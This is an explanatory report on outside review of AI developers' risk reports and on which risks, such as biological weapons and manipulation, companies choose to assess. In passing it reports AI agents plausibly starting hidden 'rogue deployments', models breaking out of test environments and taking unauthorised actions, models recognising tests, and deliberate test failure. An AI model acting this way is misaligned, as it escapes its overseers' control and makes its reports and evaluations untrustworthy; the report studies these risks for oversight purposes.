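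A small survey can look more reassuring than it is. If 20 randomly chosen employees answered and none thought a model could do a researcher's job, as many as 14% of the whole staff could still think so, at 95% confidence. A larger survey would reduce this uncertainty but would not show whether the staff were right. Employees know a lot about how a model performs in their own work, but they can all make the same mistake about it. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer.

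METR also objected that Anthropic had paid too little attention to what might happen before full automation. A model that cannot replace a research team might still speed it up enough to create some of the same dangers.

Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field. With only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. A company that reaches the right answer by a weak argument may reuse that argument for its next model, when the answer could be wrong.

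After seeing Anthropic's planned changes, METR wrote a second version of its review. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still finds the conclusion inadequately supported. So outside review had corrected errors in how Anthropic presented its evidence, but editing alone could not repair the argument.

### Terms of access at four companies

METR also assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together in a pilot. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the companies' internal use of AI, so METR did not have to wait for a product release. Each company gave METR access to its most capable model then in internal use, including the model's raw reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was improving.

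The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. However, the companies could remove or anonymise non-public details about themselves, and METR mentioned these changes only if it thought the details were important to its conclusions.

Any company could also have left the pilot without public notice before it approved the use of its information. Besides the four that stayed, a fifth could have joined and then left because it disliked what METR was finding, and a company with something to hide would have had the most reason to leave.

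METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies. This dependence affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions, such as how hard to resist a redaction. In some cases, METR left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on the overall assessment.

METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission. The agents did not have the means to make these deployments very hard to stop, but METR expected them to become substantially harder to stop in the following months. As the table above shows, METR had reasons to be lenient, so readers might take this unwelcome finding more seriously.

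The greater editorial freedom in one project did not carry over to the next. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to review and approve what METR published. Lawyers can reasonably check for trade secrets, but a veto for communications staff is harder to justify because their job is to protect the company's reputation. An agreement could let the company remove confidential facts but leave every judgement about risk to the reviewer.

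### Outside testing of biological risks

Outsiders were testing for biological risks before companies had formal policies on them. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* describes more than 150 hours of work with biosecurity experts over six months in 2023. The experts used a secure interface without the monitoring that applied to the public, and tried to get dangerous information from the model. This was not external review as the term is used here, because the experts learned what the model could do but did not judge a written argument about whether the company should release it.

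SecureBio now does much of the outside testing. It had access to early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for about a week in April 2026, with the biological content filters off. SecureBio found that the model beat every human expert score on its written tests, but the results were less conclusive on longer tasks. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the next model scored higher than any earlier model on three of four knowledge tests.

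SecureBio has published rules to protect its independence. It sometimes accepts money from companies to cover its costs, but never on terms that depend on the results, and it discloses the funding. SecureBio controls its own methods and conclusions. A developer can ask it to remove confidential business information but cannot have a poor result removed. SecureBio also keeps some test questions private, so it can check whether a model does suspiciously well on the ones it has shared. These rules follow a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations. SecureBio helped write that standard, so an outside check on whether evaluators follow it would be useful.

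Some of the people who might review the tests also helped make them. SecureBio helped develop several of the biological tests that Anthropic used for Claude Mythos Preview, according to an online summary titled *SecureBio*. That experience would be valuable in a reviewer, but someone who had helped write a test might be slow to notice that it measured the wrong thing, even if nobody was paying her.

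Scientists who test models, such as the microbiologist David Relman, can also speak to journalists. *How to solve AI biosecurity* quotes a New York Times investigation based on transcripts that scientists had shared. The newspaper concluded that even publicly available models had given detailed help with acquiring and using biological weapons. Journalists do not need a company's permission to publish, so their scrutiny is more independent than most. But a transcript shows only what a model wrote, so other specialists have to judge whether it was correct and whether it would have helped someone who did not already know the answer.

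### Are biological judgements reviewed as thoroughly?

Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 did not cross the threshold of being able to replace the scarce specialists needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. A group of outside researchers, using only public evidence, agreed that it probably did not, but they were uneasy about how Anthropic had reached its decision.

Much of the decision depended on the opinions of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten. Only three commented on the model's usefulness for chemical weapons. The researchers estimated that, in one automated test, human participants had two to ten times the model's resources, so a larger computing budget might have raised its score. They wanted Anthropic to show how the score changed as the budget grew.

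The researchers' main complaint was that Anthropic had not disclosed any outside assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks comparable to those for some other risks, including autonomy, for which it had given outside organisations a near-final version of the model. They suggested that an outside assessor should at least see all the non-public data behind such a decision, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. SecureBio has described a similar arrangement in a report on one of Anthropic's recent Risk Reports, so Anthropic could extend an existing practice to major releases.

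People without this access can check only some of a company's evaluations. In 2025, Epoch AI found that outsiders could clearly interpret the results of only one kind of biological evaluation, automatically marked question-and-answer tests, because companies published too little about the others. These tests made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's. A company that adds expert exercises and laboratory studies may improve its judgement but make that judgement harder for the public to check.

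Published documents show plenty of outside testing for biological risks, but much less outside review of Anthropic's reasoning about them than about loss of control. On loss of control, METR has read private drafts, questioned staff and said which parts of Anthropic's argument it rejects. Anthropic has no obvious reason to regard biology as less important, since its proposed legal framework for AI gives biological weapons and loss of control equal prominence.

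One innocent explanation is that governments review biological judgements thoroughly but keep the reviews secret because the details would help an attacker. But they could still safely disclose that a review took place, what qualifications the reviewers had and whether they agreed.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that the Trust could have requested an external review of Anthropic's August Risk Report but had not. He thinks it should at least request one for the next report, which is due by mid-February 2027. Anthropic can also arrange a review without a request.

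thezvi's own commentary shows both the value and the limits of an independent reader. He went through the misalignment argument claim by claim, and rejected Anthropic's claim that its threat modelling was sufficient. He thought that ruling out eight specific routes to disaster was weak evidence about a ninth that nobody had listed. But he found several other claims hard to evaluate from outside. METR could have asked for the missing evidence.

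Journalists read the report too, and most focused on loss of control. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) led with an unreleased internal model and the higher estimate of misalignment risk. The Next Web considered the eleven-month gap in the biological filters more serious and noted that most coverage had missed it. An outside reviewer responsible for the biology chapter would have had a clear duty to examine the gap.

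### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models for their governments. They do not depend on AI companies for business, and their governments' knowledge of real attackers makes them well suited to reviewing the risk of biological misuse.

Governments can also influence a release without formal power to stop it. OpenAI showed the US government what GPT-5.6 could do before the model's launch in June 2026. At the government's request, the company first released it only to a small group of trusted partners. No voluntary reviewer has comparable influence. But outsiders have little way to judge such a request unless the government explains it.

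Governments also have their own interests. Ministers may want AI companies to invest in their country or to stay ahead of a foreign rival, and an institute that relies on developers to grant access voluntarily may hesitate to offend them. The UK AI Biosecurity Lab has company funding despite its national name, so readers should ask whether any payment depends on its findings and who controls what it publishes.

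Companies sometimes invite former officials to read a document privately. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who oversaw a review of national biosecurity preparedness under President Obama, read Anthropic's September misuse report before publication, according to The New York Times. She said its findings supported concerns that bad actors were covertly trying to use advanced AI. Her background was well suited to the subject, but an invited comment in a newspaper is much less informative than a written review that lists what the reviewer saw and any points of disagreement.

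### What the law requires

European rules go furthest towards making outside evaluation routine. Companies that sign the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risks, which include biological weapons and loss of control. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already known to be safe enough, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

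The exception for a failed search is understandable, since there are few evaluators, but it could become a loophole if companies offered poor terms and then reported that nobody suitable accepted. Regulators could discourage this by asking to see the terms.

California relies more on disclosure. Its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) requires large developers to describe how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, and to report how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new frontier model. It does not require them to use any, so a developer could comply by truthfully reporting that no outsider had checked its work, though this might bring bad publicity. New York's RAISE Act broadly follows the Californian approach.

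The United States has no comprehensive federal system that requires outside audits or review before release, as Harvard's Belfer Center points out. For most American companies, the depth of a review still depends on what they and the reviewer agree to.

### Dangerous information and trade secrets

Companies have good reasons not to give every outside reviewer access. In biology, some findings are information hazards, meaning people could use them to do harm. A reviewer who explained exactly which dangerous question a model had answered well might help an attacker ask it.

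SecureBio withholds material on any of a list of topics that models should refuse to discuss. It also withholds some material after consulting academics, civil society groups and governments. It tells readers if the omissions affect its conclusions. The public can learn that a qualified person considers a safeguard inadequate without learning how to get past it. But readers have to trust a reviewer more when she can publish less, which makes her independence more important.

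Trade secrets are easier to handle. METR's 2025 review concerned relatively small redactions of information about training methods, data and internal research that competitors might have found useful. A confidentiality agreement protected that information, and METR could still tell readers which missing details affected its assessment. The case for secrecy is weaker when a company wants to hide an embarrassing result that wouldn't help a competitor.

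Wider access can also cause the accidents that reviewers are trying to prevent, because evaluators often switch off a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems because an outside evaluator's test environment was misconfigured. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the internet, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

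According to thezvi, models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and nobody noticed until the breach at OpenAI prompted a review of old records. A company should therefore check an evaluator's security as well as its expertise. The unnoticed access is not a strong argument for keeping all testing in-house, because OpenAI's models escaped from the company's own tests.

### Delay and the small pool of reviewers

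METR's first review of Anthropic took ten weeks, from 20 August to 28 October 2025, which is much longer than companies usually have before a release. Companies could shorten the delay by having reviewers examine the general argument in advance and then check only what has changed for each new model.

Late reviews can become outdated quickly. When METR's criticism of the February report appeared in May, the model it concerned was no longer Anthropic's best. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the much more capable Mythos Preview had come out on 7 April. The review was still a useful test of Anthropic's reasoning.

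Anthropic released a separate risk assessment with Mythos Preview, the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which describes a plan to let some external reviewers see text the company had removed from the public version. Giving reviewers the document at the start saves time, but they still need weeks to read and question it.

In addition, few organisations can do this work. METR wrote all three of the reviews of Anthropic described here, assessed four companies together, and tested a model for OpenAI. Its repeated concern that models recognise tests may well be right, but any blind spot it has will probably affect all of its reviews.

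The pool of reviewers is growing. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *SecureBio AI* that their team tripled in size in 2025 and recruited across virology, machine learning, software engineering and policy. New reviewers could learn by working alongside experienced ones, as long as they write down their own conclusions before comparing notes. If several companies paid into a fund, and the Trust or a public body chose the reviewer, it would be easier for reviewers to criticise one company without losing their next job.

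## Representation: whose concerns decide which risks are assessed

Outside reviewers usually judge risks that a company has already decided to assess. METR can tell Anthropic that its argument about sabotage has gaps, but a harm missing from the company's list may get no review. The choice of which risks get a capability threshold therefore comes before questions of expertise or independence.

Critics might object that the list is missing a serious danger, which is a question of accuracy that diverse viewpoints may help settle. They might also argue that people exposed to a harm should have a say in whether the company tracks it. This second argument is about representation, meaning whose interests and values count, and it could hold even if the company's experts had estimated every probability correctly. A teacher in Lagos may know less than OpenAI's researchers about how persuasive a chatbot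 is, but she has a stake in the elections it might influence.

### What 272 experts considered most severe

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks. They ran a three-round Delphi survey between September and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. The 24 risks come from a review that sorted 1,725 entries from 74 earlier frameworks.

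For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each was. The top level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or a comparable harm that is hard to quantify, such as the global collapse of democracy. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments took no new measures.

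| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance with practical measures | Threshold in OpenAI's 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | For some of them |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | No |
| Use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | For biological, chemical and cyber threats |
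| Concentration of power and wealth | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | No |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% | No |

The order of these five means little, since only 0.05 points separate the first from the last. Different people also rated different risks, and the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for the difficulty of understanding how AI systems reach decisions.

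The survey's percentages are probably too high. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures this way because the catastrophes are likely to be correlated. They also acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The survey also counts a $100 billion loss as a catastrophe, even if nobody dies.

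AI companies have thresholds for much of what the experts feared in two of the five categories, weapons and dangerous capabilities. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a threshold for concentration of power, or for environmental harm and unemployment, which the experts thought would still have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe after practical measures were taken.

The experts treated the AI race itself as a danger, while OpenAI's framework includes competition as a reason to make an exception. If a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It promises to do so only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, to announce the change, and to stay more protective than the rival.

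### Who the experts and testers were

Among the 211 experts who gave a region, 43% were from North America and 36% from Europe. Seventeen were from Asia, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. Weighting the answers by population would not solve this imbalance. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people, so each of its two participants would get about twenty times their present weight, and the result would depend heavily on their opinions.

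Of the 227 experts who named a type of employer, nine (4%) worked for a frontier AI company and 102 worked at universities. The ranking is therefore not just the industry's opinion of itself, although few of the experts would have seen companies' unpublished test results. Some participants may have been close to the AI safety community, since the study's co-authors, many of whom took part as experts, include staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and SaferAI, which both work on risks from advanced AI.

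Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. A trade union official who had spent years dealing with automated hiring might not have qualified. The experts judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks, and gave developers and governments the most responsibility for reducing them. The panel had a wide range of expertise but was not designed to represent the people it considered most vulnerable, and the researchers did not ask a sample of the public whether they agreed with the experts.

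The experts also disagreed about priorities. When all of them could choose three top concerns from the full list, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, and 23.5% included concentration of power. Any list of three or four risks would leave out something that many of these experts considered urgent.

OpenAI had noticed a similar skew among its own testers in 2023. More than 50 experts helped it understand the risks of GPT-4, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company acknowledged that it chose them for their research or experience in particular risk areas, which favoured people with higher education or industry careers. Most also had ties to English-speaking Western countries. OpenAI thought this had probably influenced how they interpreted some risks and probed the model's politics and values.

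OpenAI recruited more widely the next year. Its *GPT-4o System Card* describes more than 100 outside testers with backgrounds in 29 countries, who spoke 45 languages between them. A group like this is more likely to notice when a safeguard fails in a language such as Swahili. OpenAI also asked the testers to look for new risks, so they could point out neglected ones, but the company still decided which of them deserved a threshold.

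### How persuasion left OpenAI's list and came back

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had four categories of risk. One was persuasion, the use of a model to change people's beliefs, which had its own scale from low to critical. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025.

OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet the criteria for inclusion and that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It would deal with persuasion by banning the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating influence operations.

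*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collected reactions from outside the company. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, said the decision to downgrade the risk of persuasion ignored context, because persuasion might be extremely dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, or people in authoritarian states. Her objection is largely about representation, since a harm that looks modest on average can be severe for a particular group. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, objected on grounds of accuracy. He thought it was a mistake to downgrade the risk while models were becoming more persuasive.

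A safety researcher at another organisation, who asked not to be named, defended OpenAI. He said that persuasion is hard to test before release and is a more ambiguous danger than help with a weapon. The ability to persuade can also do good. Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

That research also shows that scientists can measure persuasion. It is much harder to link a given score to a greater chance of disaster, but tests of biological knowledge have the same weakness, as the Active Site trial showed. The difficulty of measuring persuasion therefore cannot fully explain why OpenAI dropped it and kept the biological category.

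OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons suggests that its definition of severe harm mattered more. The company said it could not fully study nuclear risks outside a classified setting, but it moved them to its list for further research instead of removing them. It could have done the same with persuasion. But OpenAI counts only mass casualties and vast economic damage as severe harm, so a manipulated election might not qualify, even though many voters would consider it a disaster.

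In May 2026, OpenAI reintroduced persuasion as a risk, now called "harmful manipulation", in the Frontier Governance Framework it wrote to meet Californian and European rules. The term covers activities such as election interference and influence operations. The European code of practice requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation. Some members of the European Parliament had objected in April 2025 when a draft of the code made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary.

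The new category is much weaker than the old one. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not yet for manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" and prefers to monitor how people use a model after release. It has set no level of manipulative ability at which it would withhold a model.

### Maynard's "orphan risks"

In *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, Maynard (2026) makes a broader argument from the persuasion case. He compared documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026, and found that the companies describe risks like manipulation fluently when the law requires it but mostly leave them out of the frameworks they write for themselves. He calls important but neglected risks "orphan risks", and uses "safety differential" for the gap between the risks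 a company lists and those its regulators list.

Maynard identifies four filters that determine which risks tend to stay on a company's list: whether the company can measure the risk, whether the harm is severe enough, whether anyone can audit the company's response, and how far acting on the risk would set the company back against competitors. He sees little evidence that manipulation became much more likely between 2025 and 2026. He thinks the change was that regulators had begun to influence the list.

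He also points out that when OpenAI moved persuasion into its usage policies, it kept working on the problem but gave up published thresholds, advance commitments and a dated public record of its position. As a result, outsiders could no longer easily tell whether its standards had slipped.

The filter for competitive cost is the hardest to confirm. Etzioni wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue, but the company has kept at least one expensive category. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that stronger security for its research had brought "great cost and delays". A limit on persuasion might cost even more, because it could affect ordinary chatbot conversations, but that is a guess about motives.

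The safety differential also cannot show which list is better, because regulators choose risks under political pressure and disagree with one another. For example, the European code names manipulation, but California's law defines catastrophic risk mainly by deaths and property damage and does not mention it. A difference between a company's list and a regulator's is a good reason to ask both for their arguments.

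OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework and could reconsider how it treats manipulation risk. However, the reasons it gave in August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach and the early results on Astra, concerned hacking ability, monitoring and alignment. They give little sign that its treatment of manipulation will change.

### The case for a short list

A company has few people who can assess risks and little time before each release. With thirty specialists, it could assign ten to each of three risks, but only about one to each of 24. If one of the three is an engineered pandemic, which nobody could reverse, spreading the specialists evenly across all 24 would be reckless.

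A threshold also needs a way to measure whether a model has crossed it. If a company promised to hold back any model that "dangerously concentrates power" but had no test for this, it could declare every model safe. Readers might take the company's firmer promises about biological risks less seriously too.

There is also a democratic argument for leaving some risks out of companies' assessments. A company that set a threshold for concentration of power would be deciding how much power companies like itself should have. Saeri and colleagues argue that safeguards built into a model cannot resolve dangers that come from markets and the distribution of wealth, which call for competition policy and labour protections. Someone who wants the public represented might reasonably prefer a legislature to make these decisions. This only works if the legislature acts, and the experts in the survey rated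 governments' failure to keep up with AI as a serious risk.

### The case for a longer list

Some scholars object to a small community deciding what "AI safety" means. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI Safety on Whose Terms?*, argue that no group of experts, least of all technologists alone, should decide which risks count. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, describe how overlapping communities interested in existential risk built the field through online forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions. Because people in these communities have the same influences, they can easily make the same mistakes.

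The origin of a concern does not make it wrong, and a panel of 272 experts, most of them from outside AI companies, also ranked weapons near the top. But the panel overlapped with the same community, so its agreement is weaker confirmation than its size suggests.

Other critics say that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. In Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, points to military AI systems that already kill people. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers fears of an AI takeover overblown and thinks "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). Nearly a quarter of the surveyed experts put a similar concern among their top three.

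Assessing one risk keeps a company from assessing another only if it lacks the time or money to do both. Those who defend a short list of risks by saying that staff are scarce therefore concede part of the critics' argument, that work on one risk leaves fewer people to work on others.

The strongest argument for a longer list is that OpenAI's criteria exclude some harms because of how they happen, regardless of their size. Suppose a billion people use a chatbot and it manipulates 1 in 100,000 of them into doing something that seriously injures them. Those 10,000 injuries would meet OpenAI's numerical standard for severe harm. But they would be scattered over months and countries, and the company might think it could correct the problem along the way, so the risk could fail the requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable. The figure of 50 deaths in its legal framework would not cover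 them either, because it applies to a single incident.

A company could keep a short list of thresholds and still publish a longer register of the risks it has considered. For each risk without a threshold, the company would name who is responsible, explain why there is no threshold, and describe the evidence that would justify one. OpenAI already does some of this in its list for further research. A register would help with a worry Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology raised with Goldman and Kahn, that companies might downgrade risks just as their models approach them. If OpenAI had said in 2025 what evidence would lead it to restore thresholds for persuasion, outsiders could have checked for that evidence.

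### What the public can add to a technical estimate

Companies have already consulted the public on some decisions. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and described the results in *Collective Constitutional AI*. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the public's rules. Nobody outside the United States took part, and how a model should behave is an easier subject for a vote than the probability of an epidemic.

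Members of the public can help decide how much risk is acceptable. Suppose specialists estimate a 0.2% yearly chance of an AI-assisted outbreak that would kill 1 in 1,000 people in a country with good hospitals and 1 in 100 in a country without them. Each resident's yearly risk of death from an outbreak would be 2 in a million in the first country and 20 in a million in the second. If the company had set its limit at 10 in a million after consulting only people in the first country, it would approve a model that exceeds that limit in the second. Consulting people in the second country would change the decision without changing the outbreak's estimated probability.

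People also know things about their own lives that improve a risk estimate. A teacher may have noticed that pupils trust a chatbot's advice as they would a friend's, and a nurse may know that the local hospital has no spare ventilators. In these cases, representation also brings in expertise, and the company should check these claims as it would check a virologist's.

A public vote cannot determine whether a model gives a novice useful help with a virus, or whether it deliberately failed a test. Most people have no basis for judging, and companies cannot safely show the most sensitive evidence to a large group. Publicity can also distort people's priorities. Even in the expert survey, excessive reliance on AI ranked eighth among all respondents' top concerns but only twentieth when specialists in the subject rated its severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that respondents may have found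 risks outside their own fields more striking, though the severity scale may also have missed something.

Consultation can be meaningless if the company chooses the questions and ignores the answers. Experts told the Associated Press that AI companies seem to be trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, and a well-publicised citizens' panel could help them do that. A company could guard against this by letting an outside body choose the participants and write the questions, and by promising to answer each recommendation publicly. The panel could meet once a year, rather than for every model, to review the list of risks and the limits on them, and leave specialists to judge whether a particular model exceeds those limits.
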